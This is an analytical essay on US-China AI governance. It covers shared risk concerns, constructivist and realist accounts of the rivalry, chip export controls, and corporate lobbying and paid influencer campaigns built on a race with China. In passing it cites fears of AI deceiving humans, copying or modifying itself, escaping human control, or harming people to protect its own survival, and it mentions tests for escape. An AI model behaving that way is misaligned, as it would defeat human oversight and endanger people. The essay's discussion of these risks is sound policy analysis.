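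Some Chinese and Western warnings about AI are hard to tell apart. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that if AI reached an intelligence explosion, "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Fang Binxing, an engineer best known for helping to build China's internet censorship, warned that AI systems might harm people to protect their own "right to survive". The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told a US Senate committee that humans could lose control of AI within a few years, and US Congressman Don Beyer argued that even a one in a thousand chance of human extinction was too high to ignore.

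A Chinese government committee had similar worries. In a 2024 standard, TC260, which writes the country's cybersecurity standards, told companies to be careful with models that can deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves. But the standard also lists content that violates "core Socialist values", such as incitement to subvert state power, among the main risks of AI. It requires companies to suspend a user who enters "illegal, unhealthy" information three times in a row or five times in one day. Wasil and Durgin found nothing comparable on the American side.

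The two governments also sought different partners. China wanted an international AI institution within the United Nations and stressed that every country should have access to the technology. An American bill called for a coalition of "like-minded countries", which presumably would not include China.

The comparison shows that serious people in both countries hold these fears, but not how many do. Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks and didn't try to be systematic, so they would have found agreement even if most experts in both countries thought such risks absurd. They describe the Chinese scholars who worry about human extinction as an influential minority.

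### Official and company documents

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, which the researchers collected in April 2024 and read in the original languages. The documents include regulations, technical standards, company white papers and the reports that companies publish with new models. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country said to its own people. They tagged 430 passages by the risk or type of rule discussed, and graded how far the two countries agreed on each topic.

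| Agreement | Risks | Ways to govern AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users don't know how a system works; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; unexplained decisions; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks on AI content; testing models, including by simulated attack |
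| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilot projects |

The countries agreed more about the risks of AI than about how to address them. They agreed most on fairly uncontroversial matters, such as the need for reliable software.

Chemical weapons are an example of moderate agreement. The United States and China both want to stop models from helping poisoners. American documents focus on whether a model makes it easier to build such a weapon than an internet search does. A Chinese government think tank tested models for information about hazardous chemicals, but filed this under "content security", together with gambling and pornography. The American approach measures what a person could do with the model's help, while the Chinese one treats the answer as forbidden speech, so a model could pass one test and fail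 the other.

China and the United States both worried about AI that writes malicious software and about the theft of model weights. American documents gave much more attention to AI that escapes human control. American companies also worried about AI that persuades people, a danger that Chinese documents hardly discussed. But Chinese rules already required companies to register algorithms capable of influencing public opinion or mobilizing people, so the Chinese government has a related concern.

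The weak grade for privacy may partly reflect the choice of documents, because Siddiqui and colleagues left out laws that were not specifically about AI, including China's main law on personal data. The grade is therefore not clear evidence for the old idea that Chinese people care less about privacy.

The study's American half is also dated. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. The Trump administration has mostly avoided the word "safety". Siddiqui and colleagues point out that other policies survived, such as the export controls and some willingness to negotiate with China. Even so, much of the official American view of AI risk changed with the president, too quickly for a change in civilization to explain it.

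China's official view has changed too, moving toward fears that Americans had expressed more often. According to Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, in September 2026 the Chinese government published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which explicitly adds the risk of losing control. Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, also describes new caution among Chinese companies. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside tests for extreme risks, and DeepSeek paid a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control. But she cites an analysis of 857 model releases since 2021 in which only 3.6% came with a safety report from the developer. And Chinese officials still publicly dismiss talk of human extinction as American fearmongering.

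### Misunderstanding and disagreement

The two countries share many concerns, yet people assume that they don't. *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) argued that people usually underestimate how much misunderstandings, relative to disagreements on principle, undermine trust between East and West. The paper came out of a 2019 workshop of European, Chinese and Japanese scholars. Gabbott, in *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, called the paper remarkable but noted that it got little attention outside academia.

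The best example Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues give is China's social credit system. Western journalists often described it as a single score by which the government rates all 1.4 billion citizens. According to research they cite, it was a loose collection of separate schemes. Banks and other financial institutions gave out most of the scores, and many measures targeted fraud and local corruption. They add that there may be good reasons to worry about the system, but that a useful discussion has to start from how it works.

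Chinese observers also make mistakes, often treating the United States as the whole West and overlooking how much stricter European privacy law is. Such errors are more common among Western observers of China, because few American researchers read Chinese, while Chinese researchers usually read English. Widely reported American figures for China's public spending on AI research may have been wrong by a factor of ten.

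The paper also answers the claim that Chinese people don't value privacy. In November 2019 the Chinese government banned 100 apps for mishandling personal data. The ban is good evidence that people in China want protection from companies. But Western critics mostly complain about the government's own access to personal data, and the ban is no evidence that the government limits that access.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues accept that some disagreements are real and deep, including those over the relationship between the individual, society and the state, and over companies' ties to the armed forces. But they think countries can still cooperate, because countries don't need common rules for every use of AI and can agree on a rule while disagreeing about its justification. The American philosopher John Rawls called this kind of agreement an "overlapping consensus". For instance, one government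 might forbid the use of AI to help make nerve gas because an attack would violate the victims' rights, and another because it would threaten public order.

In 2009, the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong objected that agreements on rules that each side supports for its own reasons can be too "thin", with so little moral content that they hardly guide anyone. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues reply that a rule is stronger if several philosophies support it independently. That seems right for cases everyone foresaw when agreeing on the rule, but it is less reassuring for new cases, where each government will interpret the rule according to its own reasons for supporting it.

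The paper shows that misunderstandings are common, but not that they are a larger barrier to cooperation than disagreements. A Chinese official could understand American export controls perfectly and still resent them. Showing that misunderstandings are the larger barrier would require some evidence that governments cooperate more when they are corrected.

### The same words with different meanings

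A serious objection to the evidence of agreement in documents and speeches is that the two governments may use the same words for different things. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". In the TC260 standard it covers both protecting people from AI that deceives them and protecting the Communist Party from its critics. "Human control" is also ambiguous, because it doesn't specify which humans. In November 2026 China's official summary of a summit with Trump said that AI must stay "always under human control". A model that always obeyed the Party and helped the police track Uyghurs would meet that condition.

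The objection holds for surveillance and censorship, where both countries' support for "safe" AI should not be counted as agreement. The objection is weaker for loss of control, which would threaten the Party along with everyone else. Thorbecke argues that China's efforts should be taken seriously because a government so concerned with control has little incentive to let machines act unchecked. Those efforts would still make other countries safer, though China's motive might be selfish.

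Ambiguity isn't a problem only between China and the West. Participants in *Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of AI ethics in different countries, complained that widely used frameworks rely on particular cultural assumptions about words such as "harm" and "fairness". Americans also disagree about what "human control" of superintelligence should mean, since it could mean control by a few executives.

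One remedy is for negotiators to discuss how they would judge specific test results, which would teach them more about where they agree than comparing definitions of safety. Both governments would probably call it a failure if a model copied itself to another computer without permission. If a model helped a user organize a peaceful protest, the Chinese government might well call that a failure, and the American government should not.

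### Which differences matter for cooperation

Talks on AI between China and the United States require very little agreement on values. Misunderstandings matter most for these talks, which can also correct them with little effort. The most relevant difference is over who should take part: China prefers the United Nations, while the United States has preferred its allies. The two governments can avoid that argument by meeting alone.

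Incident warnings require agreement on what counts as an incident. Both countries worry about stolen model weights and AI-written malware, so a short list of technical events would probably be enough. A vaguer agreement to report "harmful" AI would be a mistake, because Chinese officials could use it to ask for help against dissidents. The weak agreement on disclosure is another obstacle, since governments that expect developers to reveal different things will have different information to share.

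Different ideas of safety cause the most practical trouble in shared testing. Before experts can test a model together for chemical weapons risks, they have to decide whether to measure forbidden answers or how much the model helps an attacker. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that governments first agree on which dangerous capabilities to test for and which results would cross a red line. They would leave ordinary product safety, such as reliability, to international standards bodies, where national security is less of a concern. Neither kind of test requires agreement about free speech, as long as it excludes political content.

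Binding limits are the step most likely to meet real disagreement. The documents showed only weak agreement on limiting computing power at all, even though a ceiling on the computing power for one model doesn't depend on anyone's view of socialism. Enforcing a ceiling could also give governments more power to watch what companies and researchers do, which is a greater worry where courts can't restrain the government. Public opinion might matter too. Chinese people overwhelmingly think the benefits of AI outweigh the drawbacks, while most Americans don't, so a limit that delays new AI would be easier to defend to Americans. However, the Chinese government answers to its public less directly.

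## The constructivist account of the rivalry

Chinese and American officials fear many of the same things from AI, but they also fear each other. Constructivists in international relations think states' interests depend on shared ideas and identities as well as on material power. On their account, the two governments have learned to see each other as rivals, and they keep the rivalry going by acting on that view. Another explanation may be that both countries are powerful and neither can be sure what the other will do.

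### Wendt's theory

The best-known example in constructivism comes from the American political scientist Alexander Wendt. In *Constructing International Politics* (1995), he pointed out that the United States has less to fear from 500 British nuclear weapons than from five North Korean ones, because Americans and the British regard each other as friends and each side knows that the other does. Anyone who only counted warheads would expect the opposite.

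Wendt was replying to John Mearsheimer, a leading realist. Realists explain international politics mainly by power, because no world government protects states and they have to protect themselves. Wendt accepted much of this, and agreed that states can attack each other, can't be certain of each other's intentions, want to survive and act rationally. But he denied that these facts are enough to make states hostile. He wrote that he couldn't be certain of his own safety when he walked to class, but an attack that is possible may still be very unlikely.

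Wendt argues that whether states are hostile depends on a social structure made of shared knowledge, material resources and practices. In AI, the chips and models are material resources, and each government's beliefs about the other are the shared knowledge. The structure lasts only while people act on it. The Cold War shaped relations between the great powers for forty years and ended when those powers stopped acting as if they were in one. But Wendt didn't think that believing something makes it true. His example was the Aztec ruler Montezuma, who supposedly took the Spanish for gods, with disastrous results.

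In *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), Wendt described three roles that states can give each other:

- Enemies don't accept each other's right to exist as independent states, so they see no reason to limit their violence.
- Rivals accept each other's right to exist, but may use limited force to settle a dispute.
- Friends settle their disputes without war and help each other against attack by anyone else.

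The United States and China are rivals in this sense. They trade, hold summits and recognize each other's governments, though they might fight over Taiwan. Most versions of the race frame fit this role, because a country that loses a race for markets or prestige still exists afterward. But if the winner would gain permanent dominance, the loser's independence is at stake, and the two countries begin to look like enemies. The civilization frame makes the role harder to change, because it bases the rivalry on who people are.

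### The identity loop

According to Wendt, states learn these roles from how they treat each other. The history of AI policy since 2017 can illustrate the steps:

1. One state does something that could mean several things. In 2017 China published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.
2. Another state interprets the act through the identity it has already given the first. American defense officials already saw China as a challenger, so they could take a largely economic plan for a military one.
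3. It answers the act as it has interpreted it. From 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China.
4. The first state interprets the answer in the same way. Chinese officials already saw the United States as a power trying to hold China down. The restrictions seemed to prove it, and China pushed harder to make its own chips.
5. That push confirms the other state's original view, and the loop starts again.

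An identical plan from Japan would probably have caused little alarm in Washington.

The loop can produce a self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that becomes true because people act on it. A sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to fail and all withdraw their money at once. Wendt thought power politics often works like this. A state that arms because it expects hostility gives its neighbors a reason to be hostile, and they arm too.

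A prophecy is self-fulfilling only if it wouldn't have come true anyway. If China had always intended to use AI to dominate other countries, American officials who feared this were right. This is hard to check, because nobody can observe a China that never faced chip controls. But Chinese governments have wanted technological self-sufficiency since Mao's time, so the controls can't have created that aim, though they probably made it more urgent.

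The loop can also build trust. Wendt's example is the Soviet Union of the late 1980s, which deliberately reassured the West and so changed what Western governments expected of it. But he didn't recommend reassurance in every case. A state that really wants to overturn the existing order will prosper if others are naive about it, and states caught in a spiral of distrust can't always get out.

### Chip controls as securitization

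Constructivists also study how an issue becomes a matter of security. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitization in 1998. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, list its parts: a speaker, a threatened object, an audience, and the exceptional measures that the audience accepts. A securitization succeeds when the speaker persuades the audience, whether or not the threat is real.

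The chip controls of October 7, 2022, are a useful example. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, an Oxford master's thesis, collects what officials and critics said about them. The parts of the theory correspond roughly to these:

- Speaker: the US Commerce Department and its secretary, Gina Raimondo.
- Threatened object: American national security. The department said that the Chinese armed forces used supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles.
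- Audience: Congress, the chip industry, and the allied governments whose companies make chips or the machines that print them.
- Exceptional measures: a license requirement for advanced chips going to anyone in China, including civilian buyers.

The measures were unusual. In 2020 American companies sold China an estimated $22.6 billion of goods subject to export controls, and 97.9% of those sales needed no license. One semiconductor expert told the New York Times that five years earlier he would have called the 2022 rules an act of war.

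The speakers fit the theory less well. A securitizing speaker should magnify the emergency, but American officials played down how drastic the controls were. Raimondo said the United States was "not seeking a decoupling from China", and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen denied wanting to hold back China's economy. The Commerce Department also didn't need to persuade an audience, since it already had the legal power to issue the rule.

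A defender of the theory can reply that others had already persuaded the audience. A House committee questioned Huawei about its ties to the Communist Party in 2012, and the National Security Commission on AI warned about China in 2021. This is plausible, but a researcher can nearly always find an earlier speech, so the reply also makes the theory harder to test. The audience has also never fully agreed. The Trump administration has since let Nvidia sell China one of its better chips under certain conditions, and governments don't usually license the sale of something they consider a threat to national survival.

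### American and Chinese stories about technology

Several researchers have looked for these identities and threats in official texts. Retzmann's study of how the two governments describe their technological competition covers the longest period, from 2000 to 2023. The American texts include national security strategies, State of the Union addresses and the reports of two congressional commissions. The Chinese texts are white papers, reports to Party congresses and articles from the state news agency Xinhua. Retzmann read them as stories, each with a setting, characters, a plot and a lesson. Zhang's *National Identity and Strategic Competition* (2026), a shorter paper on the same theme, uses Retzmann's study as a main source.

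The American story about China changed gradually. Officials under George W. Bush and Barack Obama described China as a competitor that might still become a partner, or even a democracy. Obama recalled at a public meeting in 2010 that Americans had once worried about Japan in almost the same words. From 2017 the Trump administration described a return to competition between great powers, and the Biden administration later described a contest between democracies and autocracies. Officials had worried about Chinese technology throughout, but it became central to the story once they saw it as a tool of dictatorship.

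Retzmann suggests that the contest with autocracy appealed to Americans because their own country was so divided. It gave them an Other, an outside group against which they could define themselves. That may be right, but the texts can't confirm it, because they record what officials said, not how it affected the public.

In the Chinese story, a great nation is recovering from a history of foreign humiliation, and a declining United States is trying to stop it. American officials called Obama's "pivot" to Asia a response to Chinese assertiveness in the region, while Chinese officials said the pivot had caused the tension. One would expect such opposite accounts of cause and effect if the identity loop were at work. However, Retzmann used only Chinese texts published in English, which the government writes largely for foreigners, so they are better evidence of how Beijing wants to appear than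 of what its officials believe.

Bode, Ducci and Lee (2025), in *Narrating and Practising the US–China "Tech War"*, traced a similar change among American officials in the Obama and Biden administrations, from the idea of a "capitalist peace", in which trade makes war less likely, to the idea of a "tech war" between great powers. Bode, Ducci and Lee think this understanding built up gradually through what many officials said and did, and that nobody planned it. If so, the race frame could have spread without anyone setting out to deceive the public, even if some of its promoters also had commercial motives.

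### Threats and risks in American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells counted words and themes as well as interpreting them. They chose 25 American texts from government bodies, technical and scientific organizations, CNN and the New York Times, and labeled passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation". They wanted to distinguish two ways of treating AI as a security issue. Texts that use the logic of threat name an opponent and call for urgent, exceptional action, while texts that use the logic of risk describe harms that might come from many directions and call for monitoring and rules.

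One government can take both approaches. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mostly follows the logic of risk, while a report by the National Security Commission on AI follows the logic of threat and mentions China 696 times.

| Share of coded passages | Executive order | Commission report |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 20.3% | 3.3% |
| Militarization | 1.6% | 10.7% |

This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the texts had different purposes. Congress set up the commission to advise on national security, so it naturally wrote about armies and adversaries, while an executive order contains rules because it tells government departments what to do. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells accept that a body's mandate shapes its language. They also consider whether the president made a difference, since most of the threat-based texts date from Trump's first term, but they had too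 few texts to tell. One of Trump's orders, from 2020, mostly used the logic of risk.

In most of the technical texts, scientists wrote about protecting humanity rather than the United States. For instance, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023 put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Scholars use the term macrosecuritization for presenting a danger as a threat to everyone. This can conflict with national securitization, because a government that fears its rival most will be reluctant to slow down for the sake of humanity.

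But the two can also lead to the same policy. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a US government that makes AI companies protect their model weights from Chinese spies. The motive would be rivalry, but the same security measures would also keep out terrorists. They conclude that the choice of what to protect matters less than how a government describes the threat and what it then does.

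### Securitization in China

In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Zeng (2021) examined official Chinese statements about AI and argued that the central government was turning the technology into a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Old anxieties about falling behind in technology and the Party's concern for its own survival made this message persuasive.

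Lambach, Landwehr-Matlé and Oppermann (2023), in *Narratives of "Tech Wars"*, concluded that AI was "not fully securitized" in the Chinese policy documents they studied. They designed their study to compare the United States, China and the European Union, but the paper reports results only for China. They coded 15 documents from ministries, standards bodies and government think tanks for their view of the world, their description of other countries, and their goals. The documents mostly presented AI as a way to transform the economy. Security appeared often, but as a lesser theme. The documents rarely named the United States or the EU, and tended to refer to "major developed countries" instead.

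These findings are compatible if the Chinese government uses the language of security to get attention for what is mainly an economic program. Zeng's later book supports this reading. According to Forsyth's review in the Journal of Indo-Pacific Affairs, Zeng argues that economic priorities drive China's AI policy more than security does, and that the policy is not a unified plan from the top. Forsyth accepts the first claim but doubts the second.

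Using security talk in this way is risky because foreigners can hear it too. A ministry that calls AI vital to national security may only want a provincial governor to pay for a laboratory. An American analyst whose job is to look for threats has no way to know that from reading the same sentence, so the identity loop can operate even when neither of them is hostile.

Most accounts of the race leave out the Party's fear for its own survival. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, describes how the success of OpenAI's chatbot made China anxious about falling behind the United States and afraid that such chatbots would spread ideas that could undermine the regime. The government responded to the second fear by regulating generative AI. Beijing therefore saw a consumer product as a danger for reasons that had little to do with military power. Yet in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions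 of Militarized AI* (2025), Zeng found that Chinese military thinking showed considerable admiration for American leadership in military AI, and more interest in catching up than in overtaking.

Lambach and colleagues feared that China, the United States and the EU could trap themselves in a conflict based almost entirely on perceptions, but in July 2023 they thought this very unlikely because talk about AI was becoming more sober. That forecast looks less plausible now, because talk of superintelligence has become more common and the United States tightened its chip controls in October 2023.

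### The realist account

Realists can explain much of this history without mentioning identity. China has become far more powerful since 2000, and AI could make it more powerful still. Mearsheimer holds the harshest realist view, that a state can never have enough power to be safe, so it will try to dominate and to stop others from dominating. Andrew Kennedy and Darren Lim applied a similar idea to technology in 2018. A rising state needs innovation to keep growing, and the leading state, feeling threatened, cuts off the technology its challenger needs. They described the logic of the chip controls four years before the United States imposed them, which is a point in the theory's favor.

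The political scientist Graham Allison thinks a rivalry between a rising power and a leading one carries a serious risk of war. He calls this the "Thucydides trap", after the ancient historian who blamed a war between Athens and Sparta on the rise of Athens and the fear this caused in Sparta. Critics have found flaws in how Allison chose his historical cases, according to He and Heeks.

Other realists consider intentions as well as power. *China as a Threat and Balancing Behavior* (Papageorgiou, Can and Vieira, 2024) explains Western restrictions on Chinese technology between 2017 and 2023 with Stephen Walt's theory that states respond to threats, not to power alone. Walt measured a threat by a state's total resources, its distance, its ability to attack and how aggressive others believe it to be. Papageorgiou and colleagues drop distance because a cyberattack can come from anywhere. They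 use spying, cyberattacks and disinformation as evidence of aggressive intentions. They add that other states' judgment of those intentions is what matters, whether or not it is correct.

This version can easily handle Wendt's example. Britain has more warheads than North Korea, but American officials don't expect Britain to use them on America. But it also makes perception part of the theory. A constructivist will ask why American officials judge some countries' intentions so much more harshly than others', and realists have to explain this either by those countries' conduct or by something that looks a lot like identity.

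### Telling military from civilian AI

Uncertainty about intentions can cause a rivalry even between two states that only want to be safe. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so both arm. This happens partly because many weapons can be used both to defend and to attack. A general who sees new tanks across the border can't tell which they are for, so it is prudent to prepare for an attack.

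Kot argues that AI creates extra uncertainty because other states can't tell whether it is a weapon at all. A model that finds flaws in a company's own software can also find them in a foreign power station, and a chip works equally well for a hospital or an air force. Who owns the technology therefore matters, and other states will worry more about a country whose government can tell private companies what to do, or whose civilian and military industries work closely together.

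Kot tests this on the history of American export controls. In the 1990s Chinese state companies gained more independence and private business grew, so American officials thought they could separate civilian buyers from military ones. In 1996 they let Chinese civilians buy computers without a license if the machines rated no higher than 7,000 on a standard scale of processing speed. The limit for military buyers was 2,000. They also started an "Entity List" of foreign organizations that needed special permission to buy American technology.

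Under Xi Jinping, China adopted a strategy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to bring civilian technology into the armed forces, and the Party increased its control over business. Between May 2019 and March 2025, the number of Chinese entries on the Entity List for supporting the armed forces rose from 132 to 712. But listed companies can reappear under new names, and American officials came to think that they could never list them all, so in 2022 they applied controls to the whole country.

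This explains the form of the controls well, but is less convincing about the hostility behind them. In the 1980s the United States sold China torpedoes, artillery-locating radar and equipment for making shells, because both countries feared the Soviet Union. American officials were willing to supply the Chinese military, so they had no need to separate civilian buyers from military ones. Britain and Japan haven't cut off supplies to American AI companies, even though the United States mixes civilian and military technology at least as thoroughly as China does. Kot cites research that found deeper ties between public and private institutions in the American system, and notes that Chinese planners studied that system closely before they designed their own.

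The difficulty of telling soldiers from civilians seems to matter mainly to a state that already distrusts the other, an objection Kot considers. After China entered the Korean War, American officials assumed that any trade would help its army, which suggests that hostility can make officials stop trying to distinguish civilian from military trade. Kot proposes comparing two periods of equal hostility, one in which China's civilian and military sectors were easier to separate and one in which they were harder to separate, but such periods may not exist. The thesis also covers only one pair of countries, mostly from the American side. Kot ends up close to constructivism, treating the line between civilian and military as an interpretation that both reflects American fear of China and strengthens it.

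### Where the accounts disagree

Constructivists and realists often explain the same events, so the useful cases are those in which they expect different things.

| Change | Realism based on power alone | Realism based on threat | Constructivism |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ally builds AI as capable as China's | Fear both about equally | Fear China more | Fear China more |
| China acts less aggressively but stays as strong | Keep the controls | Ease them | Ease them, if Americans notice and believe it |
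| Americans stop seeing China as a rival, though its power and conduct stay the same | Keep the controls | Keep the controls | Ease them |

Taiwan is the closest thing to an ally with equal technology. It has dominated the manufacture of advanced chips for years, and Kot points out that this troubles Washington much less than China's progress. The difference counts against realism based on power alone, but it doesn't favor constructivism over Walt's theory, because Taiwan also depends on American protection and has no reason to attack.

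Friendship with the United States doesn't always protect a country from American suspicion, so identity can't explain everything. The United States and Japan fought bitterly over trade in the 1980s while they were military allies. When the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its best models in June 2026, the order covered citizens of allied countries, including Britain.

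The most informative case for constructivism would be a change in how the two countries see each other without a change in power, but history rarely provides one. China had not suddenly become weaker at the time of the American opening in 1971, but both governments had a powerful reason to cooperate against the Soviet Union, as a realist would expect. Relations soured after the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, which changed how Americans saw China, but the Soviet Union collapsed within three years, removing the strategic reason for cooperation. When American officials began to speak of great-power competition in 2017, China's economy and armed forces had been growing for decades. The diplomatic thaw of 2026 may be a better test.

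Realism and constructivism probably each explain part of the rivalry. Realists usually assume that states choose rationally, and in 2002 Wendt and James Fearon, who is known for explaining war by rational choice, wrote that this kind of explanation doesn't fundamentally conflict with constructivist accounts of where states' interests come from. Power probably explains why the United States focuses so much on China and so little on Belarus, which is no friendlier, while identity helps to explain why officials give some strong countries the benefit of the doubt. Neither explanation shows how much of the present rivalry would remain if both governments described it differently, which is what someone who wants more cooperation on AI safety most needs to know.

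### What the texts can show

Studies of official language are good at showing that a frame exists, when it became common and who used it. They can also show that people had a choice of frame. Obama and Trump both governed while China was rising but described it quite differently. The executive order and the commission's report came from the same political system and dealt with the same technology. Power alone evidently doesn't determine what officials say about a rival.

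It is much harder to show that what officials say affects what they do. They may choose a policy for other reasons and then find words to justify it. Or the growth of Chinese power may have caused both the talk and the controls, in which case different talk would have changed little. Zhang reads official documents from 2018 to 2025 and concludes that stories of national identity intensify the rivalry by making any concession look like humiliation. This is a reasonable guess about how leaders think, but documents written to defend a policy can't show what leaders would have conceded without those stories.

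The Biden administration's record shows the risk of inferring policy from language. In October 2023 it issued the executive order that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use as their model of calm, risk-based language. That same month it tightened the chip controls on China. Someone who read only the order would have had little idea that the chip controls existed.

Many constructivists reply that a story constitutes a policy rather than causes it, meaning that the policy wouldn't be possible or make sense without the story. Nobody can propose to win a race, for example, without first describing another country as a competitor. That is true, but the claim still needs evidence. If the chip controls depended on a particular story about China, officials who rejected the story should have opposed the controls, or at least wanted narrower ones. Researchers could check this against the records of the meetings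 where officials decided on the controls, but governments usually keep such records secret for decades. Until those records are released, researchers can learn more from experiments that give people the same facts in different frames than from another collection of speeches.

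## Who promotes the race and civilization frames

A close reading of official texts can't show how common a frame is or who gains from it. The race frame appeared in only a small share of American news about AI, according to the only large count. But companies and officials who want something from Washington use it often, and Chinese officials and state media use it for their own purposes.

### How common the frames are

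*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) is a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. The researchers searched 7.9 million articles that 325 American news sources published between 2012 and 2020, and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. In those articles they counted four frames: competition, killer robots, a world without work, and an economic gold rush. They recorded the competition frame when a term such as "arms race", "battle" or "Sputnik" appeared within 20 characters of a mention of AI.

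Competition was the most common of the four frames, with 1,702 occurrences, but in 2020 it appeared in only 1.3% of the articles that mentioned AI. More than 95% of the articles used none of the four, and many were plain financial reports.

The search missed articles that described a race in other words, so the true share was probably higher. But it also counted rivalry between companies, and competition articles mentioned Google more than any other organization, so the share for rivalry between countries must have been lower than the total. About 30% of the occurrences came from PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, which distribute press releases for a fee, so a good deal of the race talk in this sample was publicity.

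The frame's share of AI articles peaked in 2015, as it did in CSET's *Mainframes*, an earlier study of three outlets. China's AI plan came out two years later, so it can't have started this kind of talk, though it may have directed more of it at China. No later study seems to have repeated the count, and data from 2020 are a poor guide to coverage in 2026.

Newer research focuses more on who uses the frame than on how often it is used. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, examined 300,000 words about AI from politicians, officials, companies, academics, advocates and the public in the EU, Britain and the United States. Industry speakers used the race metaphor with "striking discipline", while academics and advocates kept changing metaphors.

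Leach concluded from the Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024 that company witnesses first tied American values to lightly regulated AI, and that senators then took up the idea. The order of the examples doesn't support this very well, and the senators may already have had the idea. Senator Chris Coons worried at the first hearing that Chinese AI would reinforce the Communist Party's values, while the clearest company examples come from the third and fifth hearings.

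Nobody seems to have counted uses of the civilization frame in this way. American companies mostly contrast democracy with autocracy, which is a claim about political systems. The investor Marc Andreessen came closer to the civilization frame when he wrote that the greatest risk of AI is that China wins global dominance and "we — the United States and the West — do not".

### The China argument in American lobbying

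Technology companies have argued since at least 2018 that regulating them would help China. That year Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified to the Senate after news broke that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. According to Transformer, he called Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat". He also said that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, Americans would fall behind Chinese competitors who worked under different rules.

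By 2021, Whittaker, Ahmed and Kak of the AI Now Institute were complaining that people often treated any check on American technology companies as an endorsement of Chinese authoritarianism. They wanted to hold companies in both countries to account, and thought arguing over which country's abuses were worse distracted from that.

The argument became a regular part of campaigns against particular laws. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models before release. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, paid for a website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race with China, and its chief executive said a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead".

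Companies also began to use the argument to ask for help. OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including faster construction of data centers and looser copyright rules for training data. But companies that all want America to beat China draw very different conclusions about policy:

| Company or group | What it says competition with China requires | What it would gain |
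|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Data centers, government use of AI, looser copyright rules | Computing power, customers, cheaper training data |
| American Edge Project | No patchwork of state AI laws | Fewer rules for Meta, its funder |
| Palantir and Scale AI | More AI in the armed forces | Military contracts |
| Nvidia | Selling American chips around the world | Chip sales |
| Anthropic | Tighter controls on chips for China | Weaker Chinese competitors |

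Nvidia and Anthropic support incompatible chip policies. The premise that America must win can justify either one, so it does little to help an official choose between them. Each company adds its own view of what winning means, usually one that suits its business.

In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections). It supports candidates with a "pro-AI agenda" and opposes policies it thinks would help China gain superiority in AI. It has since raised more than $140 million in contributions and commitments, according to *The Influence Machine*. An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, had about $50 million in August 2026, when it began campaigning for data centers in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin (Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in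 battleground states* (2026)).

### The influencer campaign of 2026

In May 2026 Taylor Lorenz reported in Wired that Build American AI was behind a campaign to pay social media influencers for videos about AI and China. In April a marketing agency called SM4 had begun offering $5,000 for a TikTok video. It was looking for lifestyle and family influencers with left-leaning, mostly female audiences.

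The first phase praised American AI, and the second presented Chinese AI as a threat. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* lists jobs, data privacy and national security among the suggested topics. In one sample script, the influencer says that if China won, it could get "personal data from me and my kids", and ends by declaring support for "Team USA". Some influencers didn't disclose who was paying, according to the summary in People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026). The story clearly suited People's Daily, which is the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, but American accounts of Wired's report give the same payer, fee and message.

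Much less is known about how many people watched the campaign's videos or changed their minds because of them. The fee shows only what the sponsor was willing to pay.

A later investigation, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (November 2026), gives a better idea of how common such campaigns are. Model Republic, a site connected to the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, traced links that influencers had posted on X. Many passed through a tracking address that the marketing company Urban Legend appears to use. The investigation identified at least two dozen AI campaigns and more than 80 influencers who had "likely" been paid. One post named Build American AI as its sponsor. Others promoted selling Nvidia chips to China or attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke", and only three of the promoted articles favored caution about AI. The links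 are good evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns, but they usually don't identify the client.

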